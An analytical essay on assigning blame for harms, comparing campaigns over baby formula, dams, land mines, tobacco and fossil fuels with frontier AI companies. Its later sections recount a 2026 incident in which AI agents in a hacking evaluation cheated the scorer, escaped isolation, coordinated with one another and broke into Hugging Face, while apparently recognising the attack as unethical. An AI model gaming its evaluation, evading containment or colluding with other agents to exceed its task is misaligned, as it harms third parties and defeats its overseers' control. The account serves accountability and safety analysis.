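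Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, dealt more directly with catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups. The first script was an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

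Before the second round, details of the Hugging Face breach came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the breach. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe, which people in the first round had regarded as conjecture. The executives' warnings could still help a campaign after a disaster, as evidence that the people running the companies had known of the danger.

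Participants already supported the six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a general idea but accepted these specific measures. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. So a campaign may be able to win support for a rule without first persuading people of the worst danger it is meant to prevent.

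Some of the conservative men raised a version of the replacement excuse for states, saying that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They treated China's freedom to continue as a reason to bind both countries, which is the reply campaigners would hope for. But Americans in general have some sympathy with the motive for racing. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 59 per cent called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

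These focus groups are weaker evidence than a poll. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It also made other changes between the rounds. In the second script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people stupid, which had not worked, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. These changes may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of the large difference in how people reacted to the central argument.

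### Whether to talk about extinction

Many campaigners think the movement has always used the wrong message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of human extinction have attracted attention without moving many people to act. They take the danger seriously and want strong regulation, but they think talking about jobs and children is a better way to get it.

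They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and react to reminders by clinging to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult when the threat is a superintelligent machine that nobody has encountered. Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

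The third reason seems to me stronger than the first. If fear of death were the main obstacle, campaigns against nuclear weapons should have failed too. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss this in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that people knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a good reply, but it means that people can face the thought of mass death when they can compare it with something familiar. Engagious found much the same when it replaced the executives' warnings with a real breach.

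Online searches follow the same pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, few people searched for "AI extinction", even after famous scientists signed public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot before he killed himself. They attribute the response to the story being vivid and easy for any parent to imagine being in. Keck and Sikkink's work suggests another possible reason, which is that the story had a young victim, one product and one company to accuse. The search figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Messages about jobs also succeed, even though thousands of employers make the decisions that cost people their jobs, which suggests that a culprit is not essential.

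Extinction also came last in a larger study by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. The group wanted to explain what its proposal on the funding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called the "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that extinction scored 14 out of 100 on the study's index, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harms. These scores rank the harms against one another, so they do not mean that people were a seventh as willing to act on extinction as on environmental harms. Job losses ranked only in the middle, though they did very well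 in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

Defenders of the extinction message can reply that it persuades people. In December 2025, 75 per cent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. In Bryson Gillette's survey, which a campaign group published, 66 per cent of Americans called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and no other risk on the list scored higher. The figure was 79 per cent among those who knew most about what AI can already do. Respondents also ranked AI companies below scientific bodies and government regulators as the ones who should decide whether to build such systems.

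Brief exposure to the argument may also raise concern considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or near-extinction rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. But people who attend such an event are not typical, and people who have just read a warning may say they are more worried because they think the researcher wants to hear it.

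Most of this evidence is about belief, whereas the critics are talking about action. Both sides may be right, since a person can sincerely think that AI might end the world and still not go to a meeting about it. In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch helped organise a march in London past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. About 300 people came to what *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

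The defenders' better reply is that a narrow campaign may win only a narrow concession. Someone who protests because a data centre will raise her electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds it in another county. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed largely the same panel of Americans twice, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and early summer. Pessimism about AI did not rise over the same months, as the share who expected it to have a bad effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* answers that narrow campaigns can grow, because incident reports and independent audits help against both small and large harms. This may happen, but its author admits that nobody has shown it will happen with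 AI.

Campaigners can also use more than one message. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Engagious recommends that speakers begin with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face breach, and only then turn to catastrophe.

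### Naming a company before and after an incident

Campaigners have much less to prove after an incident, because there is a victim, investigators have traced the system to somebody, and no one has to be persuaded that such a thing is possible. The 56 per cent who chose the developer in YouGov's poll were applying the ordinary idea that whoever makes and runs a dangerous thing must answer for it.

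A campaigner who blames a company before a catastrophe must first convince people that the danger is real. If they think it is science fiction, they will see nothing to blame the company for. She must then explain why this company deserves more blame than its rivals, who are doing much the same. The British dial tests suggest that it helps to describe a choice the company is making now. If she says "This company has cut its safety tests to two weeks", she is accusing it of something it has already done, even if no harm has followed yet.

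Governments may be easier to fault before a disaster, because people can already see that there is no law. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 68 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats. The last interviews took place on 19 July 2026, the day before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. People can think a government has done too little without being angry with it, but these respondents did not need a disaster to reach that opinion.

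An incident can let campaigners condemn a company for something it did and make their warnings about the future more believable. It may also lead them to the wrong company, since a developer that monitors its systems closely and publishes what it finds will have more known incidents than one that does neither. If campaigners denounce only companies with known incidents, they give the others a reason not to disclose any.

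YouGov's question, as reported, also didn't ask people to condemn any company by name. They chose "the company that built and deployed the AI system", and some of them probably use a chatbot from such a company every day and like it. The reported result doesn't show whether they would be as severe about OpenAI, or what they would say if several companies' systems had carried out the attack together, since "the company" would then not refer to anyone in particular.

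## Earlier campaigns that blamed companies or products

Campaigners were accusing companies and institutions of unintended harms long before AI agents existed. Sometimes the public accepted the accusation, and sometimes it blamed someone else or no one. Other campaigners avoided having to blame anyone by attacking a product instead of its makers or users.

In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on transnational activism, Price (2003) saw some merit in the complaint that scholars neglect failed campaigns. Keck and Sikkink's comparisons are useful partly because they include failures. In one comparison, a boycott of a single company won one demand but failed on another.

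### Infant formula, dams and hunger

In the 1970s Nestlé and its competitors promoted powdered baby formula in poor countries with advertisements and free samples. A mother who used the samples for a few weeks could stop producing milk. If she could not afford enough powder, she might dilute it too much, often with dirty water. Many babies fell ill or died. When a Swiss group published a pamphlet called "Nestlé Kills Babies", the company sued for libel. Nestlé won in 1976 because the court held that it was not responsible for the deaths under criminal law. But the judge imposed only small fines on the campaigners and told Nestlé to change its advertising.

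American campaigners began a boycott the following year. In 1978 Senator Ted Kennedy asked a Nestlé executive whether people could use formula safely where the water was contaminated and parents could not read the instructions. The executive answered evasively, according to the textbook chapter *Social Movements*. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on marketing formula, and in 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow it. The international network behind the boycott suspended it for six months and monitored the company, then called it off on 4 October 1984, according to a case study in the Commons Library, an online collection for activists.

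Keck and Sikkink point out that the boycott ended direct advertising to mothers but did not stop companies from giving free formula to hospitals, which was their most effective marketing. They attribute the difference to the length of the causal chain. Campaigners could show that advertisements influenced what mothers fed their babies. In hospitals, doctors and nurses stood between the company and the mother, and the public trusted them to protect her from commercial pressure.

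There are other possible explanations. Deliveries to a hospital storeroom are harder to monitor than posters, and hospitals that received free supplies had a reason to defend them. Still, the public seems to have excused a company because a respected professional stood between it and the customer, even though the company sold its product partly through that professional. AI developers often have the same protection. If a hospital uses a model to read scans and a doctor signs the diagnosis, patients may blame the doctor for a mistake, even if she had no way to check the model's output.

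Keck and Sikkink also compare the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund. Activists persuaded people that the Bank was responsible for the damage done by projects it funded directly, but had a harder time blaming the Fund for hunger and food riots. The Bank lent money for a particular dam that flooded particular villages, whereas the Fund lent money to a government on condition that it cut its spending. The government might then choose to cut food subsidies, which would raise the price of bread and leave people hungry. Other people's decisions came between the Fund's loan and the hunger, and outsiders could not tell who had insisted on what because neither the Fund nor the governments published their negotiations.

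The best-known dam was Sardar Sarovar in India, for which the World Bank agreed in 1985 to lend $450 million. After protests by the people it would displace, the Bank commissioned an independent review, which strongly criticised the project. In 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan, and later that year the Bank set up an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed. India then finished the dam with other money. The campaigners had changed how the Bank answered for its conduct, but most of the villagers lost their land anyway. The Bank was blamed even though it could fairly have said that somebody else would pay for the dam if it did not.

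Campaigners had more success against the IMF when they made a more specific demand. In the late 1990s the Jubilee 2000 movement demanded that rich countries and international lenders, including the IMF, cancel the debts of the poorest countries. Responsibility for a debt is easier to assign than responsibility for hunger, because a debt has a known creditor who can cancel it. Governments and lenders eventually wrote off a large amount, although debt was only one of many causes of hunger.

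### Making the weapon the wrong

Campaigners against land mines faced a different difficulty. Many parties had done wrong, but there was often no way to tell which of them had caused a particular injury. Dozens of armies and rebel groups had laid mines, and companies in many countries had made them. A farmer in Cambodia who lost a leg in 1995 might have stepped on a mine that any of several forces had buried ten years earlier.

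Richard Price's 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* explains how campaigners got round this by condemning the weapon itself. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They collected evidence of injuries from doctors and mine clearers, and built a network of groups in many countries. They also used what Price calls grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Governments had long accepted that the laws of war forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Campaigners argued that using mines broke this rule because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to explain why.

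This approach let governments that owned mines join the campaign without confessing to a crime, because the accusation was about what they would do next. Canada, which had its own stockpile, led the negotiations, and 122 states signed a treaty in December 1997. The treaty also made future culprits easier to identify, because any member that lays a mine breaks its promise, and nobody needs to trace a particular injury to prove the violation.

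Many soldiers also said that armies could manage without mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by a retired British brigadier that found little evidence that mines had decided wars. The same year a group of retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, considers campaigns from land mines to nuclear disarmament and names four conditions that help them: uncertainty among policymakers, an issue that campaigners can reframe, ample resources and strategic partners. His list, which he presents as a preliminary assessment, does not include a culprit.

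The landmine ban has lasted, and its treaty covers 162 states, but it is under strain. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that landmines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The same article reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together just over half the total. Neither country belongs to the treaty, so their casualties are not evidence that it fails to restrain its members.

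The withdrawals are more worrying for anyone who hopes to copy the approach. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the treaty, citing regional security. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Russia never joined. Ukraine is still a member, but it has tried to suspend the treaty during its war with Russia and has used and produced mines.

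These governments argue that they cannot give up a weapon their enemy uses, though none has claimed that mines are harmless. A government might defend racing to build dangerous AI in the same way. Campaigners avoided having to name a culprit by condemning the mines themselves, but this did not remove governments' fear of their rivals. That fear was weak when the treaty was signed in 1997 and has become much stronger since Russia invaded Ukraine.

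According to Price's review, Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, built coalitions to reform corrupt systems and deliberately avoided exposing corrupt people. It appealed to self-interest as well as principle. Price contrasted this with Amnesty International's preference for principle over compromise, and thought that researchers would have to compare successes and failures systematically before anyone could say which approach worked better.

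### Discrediting the tobacco industry

Anti-smoking campaigners did accuse companies, and the results have been measured much more thoroughly than in the other cases. Researchers call the strategy "tobacco industry denormalisation", which means persuading people that cigarette companies behave unacceptably. It differs from warning people that smoking is harmful, and it avoids shaming smokers, many of whom are poor or became addicted as teenagers.

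For decades it was difficult to blame tobacco companies, because most people thought that smokers harmed themselves. Smokers who sued nearly always lost, because juries thought they had chosen to smoke and knew the risks. Internal documents did much to change this view. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks newspapers were publishing papers copied from the files of one of them, Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, its chief lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

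The documents mattered because they contradicted what the companies had told the public. Smokers who knew the risks might be blamed for their own illness, but it was harder to blame smokers whom the companies had deceived. State governments also avoided the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing over what the states had spent on treating them. Their lawsuits forced the companies to release millions more pages, and in 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for about 206 billion dollars over 25 years. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* recounts that some of that money paid for "truth", a national campaign against youth smoking. In one of its advertisements, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

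*Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) compared smoking among American school pupils before and after the campaign began in 2000, using a national survey of about 50,000 pupils a year. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database that rates such programmes, smoking had been falling by 3.2 per cent a year before the launch and fell by 6.8 per cent a year afterwards. Because higher cigarette prices after the settlement could also have reduced smoking, Farrelly and colleagues checked whether it fell further where young people had been exposed to more of the advertisements. It did, and they estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

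A later study that followed the same young people over several years suggested that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, reports this figure and a comparison of states with and without aggressive campaigns against the industry. Young adults in states with such campaigns had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie. Young adults who thought worse of the companies also tended to be at an earlier stage of taking up smoking.

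Some of these researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth", and the foundation's president co-wrote the 2005 study. But *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention* (Malone, Grundy and Bero, 2012) reviewed 60 studies of the strategy, and most of them suggested that it reduced smoking, kept people from starting and made smokers more likely to intend to quit. The evidence on some other outcomes was mixed.

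Comparing two campaigns helps to show whether the accusation itself mattered. While "truth" was running, the industry paid for its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which told teenagers not to smoke but accused nobody. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) found that young people who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though not significantly more likely to start. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because teenagers who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to "truth", and the industry had little reason to make its own campaign work.

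Several studies also found that people who saw messages against the tobacco industry smoked less largely because the messages had changed their opinion of the companies. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages*, published in 2024, reports a similar pattern for intentions to quit among women from sexual minorities.

The effect may also fade once a campaign ends. Florida started its own "truth" campaign in 1998 and later ended it. In *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) reported on repeated surveys of about 1,800 young people each. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. The study had no comparison state, so something else may have caused the rise.

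A company can therefore serve as the perpetrator in a campaign even when its customers take part in the harm, provided that people can see it deceived them. But the best evidence concerns whether teenagers buy cigarettes, while an AI campaign mostly needs voters and governments to act, because a person who stops using a chatbot is no safer from a catastrophe caused by someone else's system.

### Tracing climate damage to oil companies

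Fossil fuels are the closest of these cases to AI catastrophe. Billions of people burn them, in every country, and no single tonne of carbon dioxide causes a particular heatwave. For a long time, most accounts of responsibility focused on countries or consumers. In 2014, Richard Heede's *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* instead attributed emissions to the producers that extracted the carbon.

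Heede used production records dating back to 1854 to calculate how much carbon dioxide and methane had come from each producer's coal, oil, gas and cement. He found that 90 producers accounted for 63 per cent of the world's industrial emissions of these gases since 1751. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were states that had run production themselves, such as the Soviet Union. Chevron's share, the largest of any company, was about 3.5 per cent. Half of the emissions Heede traced had occurred since 1986, and by then or soon afterwards the producers could not easily have claimed ignorance of the danger.

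There is direct evidence that Exxon, the largest American oil company, knew about global warming. In a 2023 paper, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the warming projections that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003. They reported that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections had proved accurate, while the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was. As with the tobacco papers, this contradiction did more damage than the knowledge alone would have.

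Heede had traced emissions but not the harm they caused. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin tried to link the two in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, published in Nature in 2025. They ran a simple climate model with and without one company's emissions, including those from customers burning its products, to see how much cooler the world would have been without them. They then estimated how much cooler the five hottest days of each year would have been in each region, and used past data on how extreme heat affects economic growth to convert the difference into money.

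They estimated that Chevron's emissions had very likely caused between 791 billion and 3.6 trillion dollars in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one because each step of the calculation adds uncertainty. The estimate leaves out floods, storms and rising seas. The losses fell most heavily on tropical countries that had emitted little.

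An obvious objection to blaming Chevron is that drivers, airlines and power stations burned most of this fuel and benefited from it. One could assign the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the company that pumped the oil, the airline that burned it, the passenger who flew or the government that licensed the airport. Heede assigns it to the producer, but that choice does not establish who is guilty. Callahan and Mankin's calculation also ignores the replacement excuse. It subtracts Chevron's emissions as though nobody else would have sold the oil, but other producers would probably have sold at least some of it.

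I think the objection succeeds against using a producer's share of emissions as a measure of its guilt, but not against blaming producers. To call a company a perpetrator, campaigners need to show not only that it contributed a great deal, but also what it knew and what else it could have done. A company that sold oil in 1930 contributed to the harm just as one that sold oil in 2000 did, but only the later company knew of the danger and could have warned its customers instead of reassuring them. Consumers are less able to act alone, and many made their choices while the companies were telling them not to worry. This is why many American lawsuits accuse oil companies of deceiving the public about their products, as the tobacco lawsuits did.

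Courts have accepted parts of the argument but have not yet made anyone pay. In Germany a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the power company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his house. He used Heede's figures to argue that RWE should pay about 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his town. In May 2025 a court in Hamm ruled that large emitters could in principle be liable for such dangers, even on the other side of the world. He lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent, which the court considered too low.

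In November 2024, a Dutch appeal court ruled that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45 per cent. One of its reasons was the replacement excuse, that if Shell stopped reselling fuel bought from other producers, another trader would take over the business and emissions would not fall. The excuse may therefore work better when a court is asked to order a company to stop than when campaigners ask the public to condemn it.

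American cities and states have filed dozens of similar lawsuits, but the companies have spent years arguing that state courts have no power to hear them. In early 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in a case brought by Boulder, Colorado. By then no court had ordered an oil company to pay damages based on figures like Callahan and Mankin's. New York and Vermont have instead passed laws that charge producers according to their past emissions, and the federal government has sued to block both.

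Governments have also become easier to accuse. In a non-binding opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, for example by granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels. It added that one state can be held responsible even though many others contributed to the same damage.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases with a possible campaign against frontier AI companies. The entries are my summary. "Result" means what campaigners won, though other causes also influenced those outcomes.

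| Case | Length of causal chain | Number of producers or actors | Proof of knowledge | Available alternative | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula advertising | Short: advertisement, mother, baby | A few companies, one main target | Doctors and campaigners had warned them publicly | Stop advertising to mothers | Nestlé agreed to stop in 1984 |
| Free formula in hospitals | Longer, through doctors and nurses | The same companies | The same | Stop the gifts | Gifts continued after the boycott |
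| World Bank dams | Fairly short: loan, dam, flooded village | One lender, one government per project | An independent review | Refuse or redesign the loan | Bank left one dam and created a complaints panel |
| IMF and hunger | Long, through government policy | One main lender, many governments | Weak, because talks were secret | Disputed | Little blame; later some debt relief |
| Land mines | Short from mine to injury, but often no known user | Dozens of armies and armed groups | Not needed | Other weapons | Treaty with 162 states, after five withdrawals |
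| Tobacco | Short, but through the smoker's choice | A handful of companies | Strong, from internal documents | Admit the danger, stop marketing to the young | Large settlement and fewer young smokers |
| Fossil fuels | Long, through billions of users | 90 producers for 63 per cent of emissions | Strong for some companies | Cleaner energy, once costly | Lawsuits and new laws, but no damages from such figures by early 2026 |
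| Frontier AI | Short for one lab's rogue system, long for interacting systems | A handful of companies | Partial: public warnings, tests, incidents | Delay or stop, though rivals may continue | Not yet known |

The small number of frontier companies is an advantage for campaigners, who could identify the developers of the most capable models without searching through old production records as Heede did. Most victims of a catastrophe would also be bystanders, so a company could not blame them for using its product, as tobacco companies blamed smokers.

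Tobacco executives denied the danger in public, and exposure turned many people against their companies. AI executives have warned of the danger, so campaigners have less to expose. A document showing that a company feared its own model would reveal little, but one showing that it had promised careful tests and then secretly skipped them would be closer to the Brown & Williamson memo.

Campaigners who condemn AI models themselves have a harder task than the opponents of land mines. Land mines are easy to recognise and have few uses besides injuring people. A dangerous AI model may look like a safe one and may also be useful for writing software or finding new medicines, so campaigners would have to explain which models they mean and how an inspector could identify them. Governments that distrust one another's promises about mines would have even more reason to distrust promises about AI models,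 which they cannot see.

The most important difference is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can work out one company's share of it. Doctors had already treated victims of formula, mines and tobacco before the campaigns over those products took off, and Callahan and Mankin could estimate the cost of extreme heat only because the heat had occurred.

The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is one encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely in battle. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, and they did not need a perpetrator because everyone could imagine being blinded. The promise was easy to make, however, because no army depended on the lasers and no large industry sold them, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of customers.

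## How blame was assigned after the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

Campaigners over baby formula, land mines and tobacco could point to people whom those products had already hurt. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 did far less damage. It killed nobody, and the intruders mainly stole passwords and computer code. But the intruders were AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people had to decide whom to blame for harm that no human had ordered. California sued OpenAI over the breach within four months.

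### What the agents did

Two detailed accounts came out in August 2026. OpenAI published one as a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

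OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this, to see what they could do at their best. It ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did some.

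Many of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible, as OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They copied passwords and downloaded four private collections of code.

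Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI gives a simpler account, saying the agents were trying to find the solutions online.

No agent planned all this from the start. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to help fool the scorer, and others passed parts of them on. Some ran experiments that would help the rest but were likely to ruin their own results. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents using the message board at the time joined it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

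### Rogue agents or careless managers

Many journalists called the agents "rogue". In this account, the models escaped in a way their developers had not anticipated, and OpenAI was almost as surprised as Hugging Face. OpenAI prefers the word "misaligned", and says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models took actions that did not fit the goals of their assigned tasks.

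Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject the words "misaligned" and "rogue" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, which draws on their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They call the breach an "AI model hazard", meaning a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, the agents had no independent intent, and people at OpenAI set the goals and the limits. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence.

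Other critics had also focused on the test rather than the agents. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had given an agent built for hacking an indirect route to the internet.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a company can be to blame for a breach that its agents carried out. Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors claim more than they need to when they write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled, since the agents got past several controls. They could more easily defend the claim that OpenAI could have chosen not to run the agents, or could have stopped them sooner.

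Each account of the breach has a drawback for a campaign against building dangerous AI. Saying the agents went rogue makes the danger vivid, but the company then looks like a fellow victim. Calling the breach an ordinary security failure puts the company plainly at fault, but better procedures might then seem a sufficient remedy. People who fear a catastrophe worry about what the agents did. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot. To warn of the danger and also assign blame, a campaigner has to explain that the agents did something nobody had asked for and that particular people had decided to run them anyway.

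### What OpenAI's staff knew

The strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from its own report. Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues arranged the company's disclosures into a 64-day timeline, from the first sign of trouble to the day OpenAI found the last copy of the model still running.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Why it matters for blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. The team did not shut anything down. | Some staff had seen both kinds of behaviour that later made the attack possible. |
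| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found another message board. They advised that the test need not stop. | Staff knew what the agents were doing and considered stopping them. |
| 5 July | After an internal server crashed, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline. | Staff knew that an important safeguard had failed. |
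| 7 July | After two days of repairs, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. | This was a deliberate decision, and it came after the warnings. |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | The harm occurred. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm went off. OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents with the breach. | OpenAI had not noticed the attack while it was happening. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of experimental models, then found and stopped one remaining copy. | The company was able to stop them. |

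OpenAI met the first two tests for a perpetrator from the start, because nobody doubted that it was identifiable or that its systems had contributed to the harm. The chronology provides evidence for the other two, knowledge and the ability to act otherwise. The most damaging evidence is the decision on 7 July to restart the tests. Some of the agents reached the internet within about a day of the restart and were inside Hugging Face's systems four days after it. Although nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, the decision to restart gives accusers the deliberate act and short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink recommend.

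The chronology's entry for 27 June wrongly includes the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which Wijk and colleagues counted between 8 and 13 July. The responders in June had found an earlier message board, so the error makes their decision look worse than it was. The delay after 20 July is also less damning than it appears in the article. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test within six hours of the alarm on 19 July, and on 23 July it finished shutting down all other work that used the same family of models.

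Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. A list of alarms that preceded a disaster leaves out the alarms that turned out to mean nothing. If responders at OpenAI dealt with hundreds of odd signals a month, dismissing the one on 27 June may have been an ordinary mistake. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alarms the responders had received and what happened after each.

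That defence is weaker for 5 July, because by then staff no longer had to guess whether the alarm meant anything. They had opened a security incident, found signs of an intruder with full control of the server, and traced the problem to the agents closely enough to revoke their passwords.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test included impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. The company also says that it responded to the compromise of its server by rebuilding it, blocking the weakness the agents had used and reporting that weakness to the software's maker. When the tests restarted, agents found a different, previously unknown weakness. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster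 response.

The repairs count in the company's favour, because an indifferent one would not have made them. But the agents had found the first weakness by themselves, and it had been unknown until then, so repairing it is only a modest reason for confidence in the other defences.

The argument about a rare combination of factors would be stronger if the factors had been independent. Three unrelated events that each happen one time in ten will all happen together one time in a thousand, and a company could reasonably be surprised when they do. But going by OpenAI's own figures, one factor seems to have led to another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other task to be discussed there. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join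 the discussion. A company that gives very persistent hacking agents impossible tasks should expect some attempt to cheat.

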